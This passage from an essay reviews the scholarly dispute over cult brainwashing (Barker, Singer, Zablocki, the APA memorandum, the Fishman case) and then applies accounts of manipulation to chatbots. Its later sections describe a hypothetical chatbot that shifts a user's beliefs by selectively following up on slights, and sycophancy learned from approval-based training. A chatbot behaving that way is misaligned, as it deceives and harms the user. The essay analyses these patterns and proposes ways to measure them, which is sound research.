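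Barker had no group of this kind. Her control groups could show how members differed from other young people, but not what the guests would have done without a workshop. Comparing the guests with people who never applied would not have been enough either, because the guests had chosen to come. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 guests were already searching for a new religion, compared with 20 of 1,000 people who stayed at home, and that 40 percent of searchers eventually join, whether or not they attend a workshop, while nobody else ever does. Then 80 of the guests join and 8 of the people at home. These are the same numbers as in the tenfold case, even though the workshop has no effect.

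Self-selection can also hide a workshop's effect. If keen people join directly and members send only doubtful people to workshops, attendees could join at a lower rate than non-attendees even if the workshops persuade many doubters.

The London figures therefore leave a wide range of possibilities open. Eight percent is low for a technique that supposedly nobody can resist, but it looks rather high for a weekend invitation to join a movement that asked for most of a person's time and had a terrible reputation. The departures within two years count more directly against the idea that people who joined were trapped, although the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki later argued that brainwashing affects whether people stay, not whether they join.

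### What former members say

From the early 1970s, some parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced the movement. This could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Sometimes the deprogramming failed, and the members went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Barker pointed out that most of the kidnapped members would probably have left on their own.

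People who had renounced their movements this way became important witnesses. Barker noted in 1986 that supporters of the brainwashing explanation had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Yet several studies of former members had found that people who left on their own were considerably less critical of the movement.

Deprogramming may have produced some of this difference. A deprogrammer tells a frightened and exhausted person that they have been a victim for the past few years, and the ordeal ends when they accept this explanation. That is uncomfortably close to what Lifton's prisoners went through. Even without such pressure, the explanation is attractive to someone who has to face their parents again.

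But the two groups may also have had different experiences. Parents had most reason to pay for a kidnapping when their child seemed unable to leave, so the people with the harsher stories could include those the movement had affected most. People who left unaided might play down what happened because they were embarrassed about having joined. How people left is therefore related to what they say, but this does not show whose account is more accurate.

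Current members are no more reliable as witnesses than former members, since they tend to stress the movement's good points and leave out the bad ones. Everyone's account also becomes more selective with time. Researchers can rarely question the same person before, during and after membership, and the Passantinos noted that some studies have asked former members to answer as though they had not yet joined. Barker's count is a limited test of mind control, but it has an advantage over these accounts. It began with everyone who had agreed to attend the workshop, and whether they were still members two years later did not depend on how they remembered it.

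## The dispute over whether brainwashing is a scientific concept

Barker's figures did not end the dispute, because some defenders of the brainwashing explanation had never claimed that brainwashing worked on everyone. The best known were two Berkeley academics, the psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe, who argued as expert witnesses in American courts that a group could achieve thought reform without locking anyone up. Critics replied that this view was not science. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki then tried to turn brainwashing into a theory that evidence could refute. Chatbot users are not locked up either, so anyone measuring gradual manipulation faces the same difficulty these scholars did in telling a person who is trapped from one who is content to stay.

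### Thought reform without force

In *The process of brainwashing*, Singer called it a mistake to think that thought reform requires confinement and threats. The Chinese had applied it to ordinary citizens as well as prisoners, and she thought open violence made it harder to change someone's attitudes. She considered friendly, well-coordinated pressure less expensive and less obvious, and compared its effect to gaining weight a few ounces at a time and not noticing until one has a different body.

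She listed six conditions, and thought a programme worked better the more fully a group met them:

1. The person does not realise that anyone is trying to change them, and changes in small steps.
2. The group controls the person's time and, where possible, their surroundings. Members can keep an outside job if the group fills their lunch hours with chanting and their evenings with meetings.
3. The person feels powerless, afraid and dependent, often after giving up friends, work or savings.
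4. Rewards and punishments suppress the person's old behaviour and attitudes.
5. Rewards and punishments also teach the group's beliefs and ways of behaving.
6. The group's reasoning is closed to criticism. According to *Dr. Margaret T. Singer's 6 Conditions for Thought Reform*, a summary by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), members who ask questions come to feel that something is wrong with them.

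Singer illustrated the small steps with the story of a young man who went to a lecture. He saw a row of shoes along the wall, and a woman nodded at his, so he took them off. Everyone was speaking softly, so he lowered his voice. He wanted to ask questions but sat quietly like the others. At the end he declined an invitation to come back, and two men hurried him out through a back door. The story shows how easily people conform for an evening, though the young man could still judge for himself when he left.

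Singer considered the first condition the key to the process. Yet it was largely missing from the Chinese prisons, where officials openly told prisoners they had to reform. Lifton's and Schein's studies therefore cannot show how much concealment adds.

*Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self* (Ofshe and Singer, 1986) described how a group without a state's powers could gain a hold on someone. The group starts with something the person already wants, such as an exercise class, a cure or a spiritual community. Recruiters then offer affection and frequent invitations, and test the growing bond by asking for more involvement. The person may move into the group's housing, work in its business or hand over their savings. Old friendships fade, if only for lack of time. By then, the person would lose their home, their income and most of their friends if the group rejected them, so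 its criticism can hurt badly and its approval is a great relief.

Ofshe and Singer believed that these newer programmes could be more powerful than the Chinese ones. The Chinese programmes had mostly attacked what they called peripheral parts of the self, such as political opinions and social position, while the newer ones attacked central parts, such as family relationships, sexual experience and confidence in one's own perceptions. As evidence, they cited reports that emotional breakdowns were frequent at China's revolutionary universities and training schools for officials, which students usually entered voluntarily, but that psychotic episodes were rare among American military prisoners. Ofshe and Singer inferred that friends who know a person's secrets can do more psychological damage than jailers.

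That evidence is thin. They acknowledged that nobody had published rates of severe psychiatric disturbance, and a lack of reports about prisoners may mean only that nobody was looking. A psychiatric breakdown is also not the same as a change of belief. The encyclopedia article *Extreme Influence*, which cites their work, names four features that set coercive persuasion apart from other training: attacks on the person's sense of self, an organised peer group, pressure to conform, and control of the whole social environment. However, basic training in many armies seems to have most of these features too.

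Singer did not claim that thought reform was permanent or always successful. When cults argued that they couldn't be using it because so many recruits left, she answered that many others succumbed, and that better-organised programmes worked on more people. Her claim is compatible with Barker's figures, but it would also be compatible with much higher or lower ones, so it has to be tested by something other than conversion rates.

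### The task force and the memorandum

In 1983 a board of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main US organisation of psychologists, set up a committee on coercive psychological techniques. This led to a six-person task force chaired by Singer, which gave her a chance to make the case to her own profession. Another member, Michael Langone, worked for the American Family Foundation, a group critical of cults, which later became ICSA.

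The draft *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) defined a totalist cult as a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing and uses "unethically manipulative" techniques in ways that harm or could harm its members or others. Because the definition included manipulation, a study of totalist cults could not test whether they manipulate people.

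Singer and colleagues estimated that at least ten million Americans had been involved with cultic groups, however briefly, in the previous fifteen years. They conceded that no reliable data existed for comparing rates of harm in religious cults and in mainstream society. They suggested that researchers could get such data by picking ten to fifteen groups at random from existing lists and studying them in depth. Without that costly study, they had to rely on anecdotes and on groups that had attracted attention.

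The APA board sent the draft to two of its own members and two outside psychologists. One outsider, Jeffrey Fisher, wrote that the field had no good, hard data and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusions. He noted that the report had no data at all for its statement that a significant percentage of cult members were clearly harmed. The other, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, objected that brainwashing was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing, though he had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology. He thought psychologists should admit that they knew little about techniques of persuasion, honest or deceptive.

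In a five-paragraph memorandum to the task force on 11 May, the board of the American Psychological Association (1987) declined to accept the task force's report because it lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed critical approach. The board told the members not to imply that the APA supported their views, and asked them not to distribute the report without saying that the board had found it unacceptable. It also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

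So the board rejected the report but left open whether groups can do what Singer described. Later writers have often missed this difference. CESNUR, an Italian research centre that opposes the brainwashing explanation, claims on its website that the APA declared in 1987 that theories of mental manipulation in new religious movements lacked scientific rigour. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, an article on ICSA's website, objects to this claim, and is correct about the memorandum. But the American Psychological Association (1989) later gave a somewhat broader account of the rejection, in which the reviewers had also found that the studies behind the report lacked methodological rigour. In that account, the reviewers criticised the evidence for Singer's view without finding that she was wrong.

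### The Fishman case

The best-known court ruling on the theory is *United States v. Fishman* (1990), from a federal district court in California. Steven Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining money and securities from the settlements of shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology's influence techniques had contributed to his state of mind.

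Singer was going to say that Fishman had been strange and highly suggestible before he met Scientologists, and that their techniques combined with his condition to produce a delusional view of the world. Ofshe would have said that the church had manipulated him for nearly ten years and that he was little more than a clerk or a fall guy in the fraud. The prosecution answered that Fishman had joined only in 1986, after committing most of the fraud.

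The judge, Lowell Jensen, had to decide whether the relevant experts generally accepted the theory. At best, he wrote, they "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement". Each side had submitted a similar number of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists. Jensen gave more weight to the APA and the American Sociological Association, neither of which had endorsed the theory. Both had signed legal briefs against it in an earlier case and then withdrawn them, but he found no sign that either had changed its position on the theory itself.

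Jensen also explained why agreement was so hard to reach. Nearly everyone hands over their money to a mugger who holds a knife to their throat, and nobody doubts that the knife made them do it, but only some people give to a harmless beggar. He thought that persuasion without force resembled begging, and that experts did not agree on whether it could take away free will or on how to measure such a loss.

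He excluded Ofshe's testimony entirely. Singer could still describe her examination of Fishman, give her opinion of his sanity and report what he had told her about Scientology, but she could not base that opinion on thought reform.

The legal test measured expert opinion, so a correct theory could fail it. But Singer and Ofshe had also made their position hard to defend. According to Jensen, they claimed they could determine with scientific accuracy how much non-physical pressure would overcome the will of a person with a particular personality. They would have needed a scale of pressure, a scale of personality and data connecting the two.

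### What the critics argued

The psychologist Dick Anthony had spent years helping movements that faced lawsuits oppose Singer's testimony. He and the sociologist Thomas Robbins set out the case against her in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (2004). They wrote that most scholars who had researched these movements, including Barker and the sociologist James Richardson, thought their results contradicted the mind-control thesis.

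Critics objected to how Singer and Ofshe used the early studies. Lifton and Schein had studied people whom a government could imprison or punish, and several scholars thought the findings could not be applied to people who were free to leave. Anthony and Robbins added that Lifton and Schein had never described an almost irresistible technique. A 1956 review had also found that the prisoners in Korea who went beyond forced compliance had been somewhat sympathetic to Communism from the start.

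Defenders of the theory could reply that some Chinese programmes ran without confinement, and Jensen agreed. He read Lifton and Schein as describing a range from extreme physical coercion to fully independent choice, with religious cults, college fraternities and Alcoholics Anonymous in between. Yet even the Chinese programmes without confinement were backed by the state's power to punish.

The critics' strongest argument was that observation cannot settle whether a person acted of her own free will. If a woman gives her savings to a movement, two observers may agree about everything she heard, said and did, but still disagree about whether the group overcame her will or she decided to be generous. Anthony and Robbins concluded that the claim of involuntary conversion only looked scientific.

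This argument works against the claim that Jensen heard, but not against all of Singer's six conditions. If concealment is the key to thought reform, a movement that hides its identity at the first dinner should lose recruits when its hosts have to say who they are. Researchers could test this without settling anything about free will by telling a random half of the guests beforehand who was inviting them and why, then counting how many from each half came back.

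Anthony and Robbins also thought the label condemned unpopular beliefs. Religions have long taught that people have to leave a false self and find a true one. When a convert describes this change, believers call it salvation, while opponents call the new self an imposed cult personality. Anthony and Robbins saw the conflict as a clash of values in which one side treated intense emotion and mystical experience as symptoms. Critics also pointed out that the brainwashing explanation suited former members, as well as parents, who could blame the group, and deprogrammers, who could justify a kidnapping.

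All of that is a good reason to distrust the word and people who apply it only to groups they already dislike. It doesn't show that the process never happens, since people can have selfish reasons for saying something true.

Finally, Anthony and Robbins objected that the brainwashing model ignored what converts brought with them. They proposed that some movements appeal to people with certain personalities and then push them further. They quoted a psychology textbook that reserved the term brainwashing for a single procedure that works quickly and regularly. According to the textbook, when many factors act on people over a long time and affect only some of them, observers tend to credit the people's traits rather than the technique. Gradual influence by a chatbot would fit this description too, but it would still be a cause of the change even if it affected only susceptible people.

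### Zablocki's theory

Zablocki agreed with the critics about free will. He thought the claim that brainwashing overthrows it was unscientific because nobody could disprove it. While studying the Bruderhof, a Christian communal movement, he had observed strenuous efforts to reshape members, and he wanted to describe that process in a way others could check. Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presented brainwashing as only one of the factors that make it hard to leave a religious community. He published a fuller theory in 2001, in a book he edited with Robbins. Zablocki (2005) reprinted the theory's eight definitions and twelve hypotheses in *Cultic Studies Review*, an ICSA journal.

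Zablocki's theory is meant to explain how a few members of a group later become what he called deployable agents, who carry out the group's wishes even when nobody is watching and even when the tasks would once have repelled them. It is not meant to explain why people join. Zablocki assumed that a charismatic leader, in whom followers see something exceptional or sacred, can always attract some members. Barker's count of workshop guests hardly bears on the theory, because most of those guests never became members.

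He defined brainwashing as a set of observable dealings between such a group and a member, meant to turn the member into a deployable agent. The definition covers what the group attempts, whether or not it succeeds. A researcher can therefore establish that a group is using the process separately from whether it works. The task force's definition of a cult made this impossible.

According to the theory, only totalist groups use brainwashing, and not all of them do. Zablocki measured totalism by Lifton's eight criteria and treated it as a matter of degree, so a group that meets seven of them is probably more totalist than one that meets two. In this theory, brainwashing has three phases. The group first strips away the person's old identity, then gets them to imitate and identify with its members, and finally leads them through an experience of death and rebirth. Throughout, the group alternates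 harshness with leniency and demands repeated confessions.

Zablocki expected two changes in the member. One is hyper credulity, a readiness to adopt whatever the leader currently teaches, even if it contradicts earlier teachings. The other is relational enmeshment, in which the member's self-esteem comes to depend on belonging to the group. Each change strengthens the other. Giving up old convictions is painful, and only people who have been through it seem to understand, so the member grows closer to them and more willing to believe what they believe.

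As a result, exit costs rise. Zablocki used this term for the subjective costs a person feels when thinking about leaving. They can be material, but in cults they are more often emotional or spiritual, such as losing every friend or facing damnation. He suggested measuring them by the bribe it would take to make the person leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything less than $1,000,000.

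Zablocki used exit costs to explain extreme obedience without saying that members have lost the power to choose. If leaving feels unbearable, obeying even a terrible demand can be less painful. Supervising members who work far from headquarters is expensive, but deployable agents need little supervision. He therefore predicted that groups would use brainwashing only where these savings exceeded the cost of the programme.

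Some of Zablocki's claims can be tested. He wrote, for example, that a group would disconfirm one of his hypotheses if its members obeyed uncritically during the process but not afterwards. He did not test the hypotheses in the 2005 article, and said he was defending the theory, not showing how common brainwashing was.

### Anthony's objection and Zablocki's reply

Anthony wrote a 103-page critique of the theory for the same 2001 book. In a 2005 article, Zablocki quotes the critique at length, divides it into 98 propositions and concludes that none is at once critical of the theory, relevant to it and correct. That conclusion carries little weight, since Zablocki was judging an attack on his own work. But one of Anthony's objections and Zablocki's answer to it matter for any attempt to measure entrapment.

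Anthony asked what a scientist could measure about the feeling of being trapped. He argued that if totalist groups trap people, their members should at least leave less often than members of other groups. It would also help to have evidence that current members consciously wanted to leave and struggled to do so. According to Anthony, Zablocki had admitted that no evidence showed lower turnover in totalist movements.

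Zablocki replied that researchers should measure exit costs rather than turnover, since many organisations lose most of their recruits and still keep a stable, highly committed core. Exit costs vary from person to person, so researchers have to question individuals, as psychologists do when they measure prejudice or self-esteem. If a member would leave for $10,000 one year and for no less than $100,000 the next, her exit costs have risen. Researchers would compare members' exit costs before and after the process and test whether the increase was statistically significant, controlling for other influences where possible.

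He was right about turnover. Two movements could each recruit 100 people and lose 80 of them within two years, yet the 20 who remain might be able to leave without much regret in one movement and be terrified of leaving in the other. Only interviews would reveal the difference.

But his proposal does not fully answer Anthony, because the bribe a person would need to leave can rise for two different reasons. One member asks for $100,000 because she has come to love her work and has made close friends in the group. Another dislikes the group but asks for the same amount because she has given it her house and believes that her children will go to hell if she leaves. To meet Anthony's request for evidence that members wanted to leave, the researcher also has to ask whether a member would go if leaving had no bad consequences. Even then, a member who has come to believe everything the group teaches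 may sincerely say no.

A rise in exit costs over time is not enough either, because they probably grow in most marriages and many jobs. Zablocki's comparison therefore needs similar members who have not been through the process. They would be hard to find, because groups may choose their most devoted members to go through it.

Anthony and Zablocki also disagreed about whether the theory was testable. Anthony pointed out that in 1998 Zablocki had called brainwashing a conjecture and left a testable theory for the future. Zablocki answered that only his explanations of why brainwashing works were conjectures, and that anyone could test whether it happens and has the effects he described. His answer fits the twelve hypotheses better than it fits the 1998 article, whose abstract refers to moving beyond "mere conjectural plausibility". The theory seems to have become more testable between the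 two publications.

### Where scholars stand now

The two sides still publish largely in their own outlets. Kent and Lindquist, whose 2019 article appeared in another ICSA journal, describe the field as highly polarised. Scholars on both sides have appeared as expert witnesses, and some can make a lucrative career of it. Some movements have also sponsored academic work or hired scholars as consultants, not always openly. Kent and Lindquist found that it remains unclear in the debate whether "brainwashing" means a person's psychological condition or a programme that a group runs. Two scholars can therefore disagree about whether it exists while talking about different things.

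Kent himself takes a side in the dispute. In *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)*, he argues that Scientology confined and re-indoctrinated people in this programme, and that "brainwashing" is a suitable term for it. The term may fit, but a case that involves confinement cannot show whether thought reform works without confinement.

On the other side, the Italian scholar Massimo Introvigne, who founded CESNUR, has long argued against brainwashing theories. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing’s second act still targeting religion* (2026) summarises a recent article in which he and Marco Respinti warn that the idea has returned through laws against human trafficking. Prosecutors in Argentina, they write, have treated volunteer work in religious groups as forced labour obtained by psychological coercion. Courts have rejected some of these accusations, while others are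 pending. Introvigne says that when members denied being victims, the authorities took the denial as a sign of manipulation. He and Respinti are campaigning against these prosecutions, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, though, no member's answer could have counted against the accusation, because prosecutors treated both admitting and denying being a victim as evidence of coercion.

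After members of the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, many of the defendants facing the death penalty said that their leader had controlled their minds. *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2020) quotes a newspaper's judgement that this had little if any effect on the outcome. The dispute over brainwashing began with religious movements, but the paper also records people applying the concept to terrorist groups, corporate culture and violence between individuals.

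### A test both sides could accept

Zablocki and Anthony agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither wanted researchers to measure free will. Anthony thought any theory had to allow for differences between individuals, and Zablocki said his did. Anthony also praised questionnaires that measure dogmatism and authoritarianism, so he had little reason in principle to reject one about exit costs.

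To answer both men, researchers could begin by choosing groups at random, as the task force itself suggested, without first deciding which ones were manipulative. They would score each group on Lifton's criteria. They would interview newcomers on arrival and at regular intervals afterward, away from other members, and keep interviewing those who left. Each time, they would ask what the person would lose by leaving, what would make them leave, and whether they would leave if they would lose nothing by it. They would also look for signs that members carried out the group's wishes when nobody was watching.

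Zablocki's theory predicts that exit costs and unsupervised obedience will rise more among members who go through the intensive process than among similar members of the same group who don't. If Anthony was right that personality matters more, much of that difference should disappear when researchers compare people who arrived with similar personalities and beliefs. The researchers would also have to report how many people wanted to leave but felt unable to, because they can't learn this from a conversion rate or a bribe.

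Zablocki's full theory requires a group with a charismatic structure, so it does not apply to a person alone with a chatbot. His measure of exit costs is easier to transfer. A researcher could ask regular users how much they would need to be paid to give up the chatbot for a month, and whether they have wanted to use it less but couldn't. The second question would distinguish people who demand a large sum because the chatbot helps them at work from people who have repeatedly tried and failed to stop.

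## When influence built up over time counts as manipulation

Influence isn't manipulative just because leaving is hard. To judge manipulation fairly, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on whether they dislike the result, and that still applies when the influence takes months.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose that a woman wants her brother to stop smoking. She could go about it in several ways.

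| Kind of influence | Definition | What the sister does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Influence through reasons and evidence that the person can examine | Shows him the death rates for smokers and answers his questions |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning | Sobs whenever he lights a cigarette and says he is killing their mother |
| Deception | Manipulation that works by causing a false belief | Says his doctor rang with bad news, which is a lie |
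| Coercion | Influence through a threat or incentive that the person cannot reasonably resist | Says she will put him out on the street tonight unless he stops |
| Nudging | A subtle change in how a person encounters a choice, which leaves every option open | Moves his cigarettes from the kitchen table to the garage |

The first four definitions largely follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

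Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate people. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent fatality rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

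Most real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about her body. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, doubt that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is always clear, for instance when someone picks only the facts that support their case. This selection becomes especially important over many conversations.

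### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions. Nagging is harder to explain, because a parent nagged into buying a phone may believe nothing false. In 2025 Noggle therefore added giving in against one's better judgement as another kind of mistake.

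His 1996 account depends on what the manipulator regards as faulty. Other philosophers ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. Their version is easier to apply to a chatbot, which may not regard anything as faulty, but it requires the researcher to know the truth. If a woman comes to believe that her colleagues are working against her, for example, someone has to find out whether they are.

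Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits gradual influence well, and Singer also considered concealment the key to thought reform. But *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects cases in which the manipulation is obvious. In one, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

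Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that these women knew about the pressure and still decided for themselves. Klenk's second objection doesn't depend on the examples. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulates people would then depend on how alert they are.

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. The manipulator may still know of such reasons. For example, a parent who bribes a small child to brush her teeth has good reasons in mind but isn't trying to show them to her. Klenk thinks this kind of manipulation is often permissible.

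None of the three accounts is generally accepted. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, argue that no definition could cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem, which researchers can do without an agreed definition.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

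El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they decide. Outcome harm comes from the result. A chatbot that gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily does no process harm, but if the person develops an eating disorder, that is outcome harm. The brother who gives up smoking out of exaggerated guilt suffers process harm but no outcome harm.

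The same paper lists six groups of mechanisms through which a chatbot can persuade:

- building trust and rapport, for instance with flattery
- seeming human
- adapting to the individual user
- deceiving the user or hiding relevant facts
- openly manipulative strategies, such as threats or turning the user against other people
- changing how choices appear, for instance by cherry-picking

Not all of these techniques cause process harm. Adapting to the user causes little by itself, and a good argument often has to be adapted to its audience. But adapting to the user makes other techniques more effective, as when a chatbot frightens someone it has identified as anxious.

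The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but only where significant harm occurs or is likely. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions in Article 5(1)(a), and a case has to meet them all. Someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Finally, this must cause significant harm to somebody or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in 2026 added two bans to Article 5 and rolled back nothing already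 in force, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*

The EU AI Act takes slow influence into account. Recital 29, part of the introduction that explains the law's purpose, mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time". It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the EU did not adopt the hidden-influence view. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that cumulative effects, duration and reversibility help determine whether a harm is significant. But the ban applies only if the influence leads to a decision, so it may not cover influence on a woman who has come to distrust her colleagues but has done nothing about it.

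In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) chose a broader test than the EU's for their experiments at Google DeepMind. They use propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy (how much it changes people's beliefs or actions) as a proxy for outcome harm. They also count effects well short of significant harm, because seriously harming participants would be unethical and small harms to individuals can add up across a society. A developer can measure propensity before releasing a model, but a long conversation may contain no single message that an evaluator would mark as manipulative.

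### When every message is acceptable

El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". This could happen to the woman who discusses her colleagues with a chatbot. Suppose that every evening she mentions one slight and one kindness from her day at work, and the chatbot asks a sympathetic question about the slight but ignores the kindness. She spends the evening thinking about the slight and forgets the kindness. Everything the chatbot writes is true, and a friend might have asked the same question.

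Suppose she starts out 20 percent confident that her colleagues are against her, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a slight is 1.2 times as likely if they are against her as if they are not, and that a kindness is 1.2 times as likely if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each slight multiplies the odds by 1.2 and each kindness divides them by 1.2. After twenty evenings, the slights and kindnesses cancel out, so she should still be at 20 percent. But if she counts only the slights, she moves to just 23 percent after the first evening and reaches 91 percent after the twentieth, when the odds have grown about 38-fold.

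She has responded reasonably to every slight, but she mistakenly treats the slights as a fair sample of her days at work, and the chatbot's questions encouraged this. In any one transcript, the chatbot attends to whatever had upset her, as a good listener does, so a reader would need to see all twenty to notice that it never went back to the good news.

Everyday language already has words for manipulation that takes more than one act. Nagging, for example, requires repetition. When the father in Klenk's example first says that he will be sick with fear, he may simply be telling his daughter how he feels, but repeating it turns it into a guilt trip. All three accounts can cover such cases. Noggle's includes misdirected attention, and the woman's attention is misdirected after twenty evenings. The hidden-influence view can apply because she can't easily see how the chatbot selects its topics,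 even though she can read every message. On Klenk's view, the chatbot's way of choosing messages could be the careless method.

A sequence of messages can be wrong even if no message in it is wrong in light of the earlier ones. The chatbot was at fault for never mentioning a kindness, though it didn't have to mention one on any particular evening. Asking about a slight was as harmless on the twentieth evening as on the first. Nagging is different, because the twentieth request is worse than the first.

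### What could count against the charge

If a series of messages can be manipulative even when no single message is, anyone who dislikes a person's new beliefs can claim that the series manipulated them. Singer's account of thought reform had a similar weakness, since no conversion rate could count as evidence against it. A critic of chatbots could argue that flattery proves manipulation, that disagreement was only a way to win trust, and that contented users haven't yet noticed they were manipulated.

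Critics can avoid this by naming the pattern before they read the transcripts. In the example, the pattern is that the chatbot follows up slights more often than kindnesses, and a researcher can count both. If it followed up 11 of 20 slights and 10 of 20 kindnesses, the charge fails, however suspicious the woman has become. The pattern would be there if it followed up 19 of the slights and 1 of the kindnesses, even if she hasn't changed her mind. Zablocki's definition of brainwashing likewise separated what a group does from whether it works.

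The count also needs a comparison, because friends also ask more about bad news than good news. The researcher could have the same model talk to people who think their colleagues like them. If it mostly follows up on kindnesses with these users, it is repeating each person's view back to them, which is a form of sycophancy. If it mostly follows up on slights with everyone, it may just respond more to bad news. Researchers should also report how many patterns they looked for, because someone who checks fifty will probably find a few by chance.

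One drawback of these precautions is that a test requiring a named pattern will miss any influence a chatbot has through a pattern nobody has thought of.

### Whether a chatbot needs an aim

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can have one. Even in people, the intention need not be conscious. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, without realising that she is trying to make them feel guilty. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone wants to get their way and is reckless about how they do it.

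The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views on whether machines can manipulate people. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate anyone. One could also say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or hold designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent it.

Jones and Bergen suggest looking at how the behaviour arose. A model may produce manipulative text because its training data contained examples, because its developers rewarded it for persuading people, or because someone instructed it to persuade. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases where a system can give true answers but gives false ones when instructions or rewards favour them. This definition excludes random factual errors and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model has beliefs.

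Developers train many chatbots partly by having people compare replies, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The reward is the same whether people prefer a reply because it is accurate or because it flatters them. This resembles the indifference to reasons in Klenk's definition of manipulation.

But Klenk also requires an aim. Training on approval might stand in for an aim to please the woman, but not for an aim to make her distrust her colleagues. If sympathy about slights pleases her most, her growing distrust is a side effect. On Klenk's account, then, the chatbot could be manipulating her into enjoying the conversation, and the false belief would be a resulting harm.

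A developer could test whether the reward produces the pattern by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for approval and the other for accuracy. If only the first copy keeps returning to slights, the pattern exists because it earned approval, and evaluators can reasonably accept that in place of an aim. Without this comparison, knowing that developers rewarded approval is not enough, since people also approve of honest and useful answers.

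The EU ban can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate them highly during training. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame, but a researcher can record what a chatbot does, and what happens to its users, without knowing whether anyone intended it.

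### Four criteria and five hard cases

Four questions could help to separate manipulation from other long influence.

1. Would the person endorse the process if they saw all of it?
2. Does the influence respond to evidence, so that it would have pushed in another direction had the facts been different?
3. Can the person still reach outside views?
4. Does leaving get harder?

The table applies them to typical versions of five cases.

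| Case | Endorses the process? | Responds to evidence? | Outside views reachable? | Leaving gets harder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A religious conversion that the convert welcomes | Yes, but perhaps because of the conversion | Only in part | Depends on the group | Usually |
| Long psychotherapy | Yes, if the client knew what to expect | It should | Yes | Often, for a time |
| A patient tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
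| A chatbot that argues someone out of a conspiracy theory | Perhaps only afterwards | Its arguments may, but its conclusion may be fixed | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that confirms a false belief the user brought along | Probably not | No | Yes, but not from the chatbot | Possibly |

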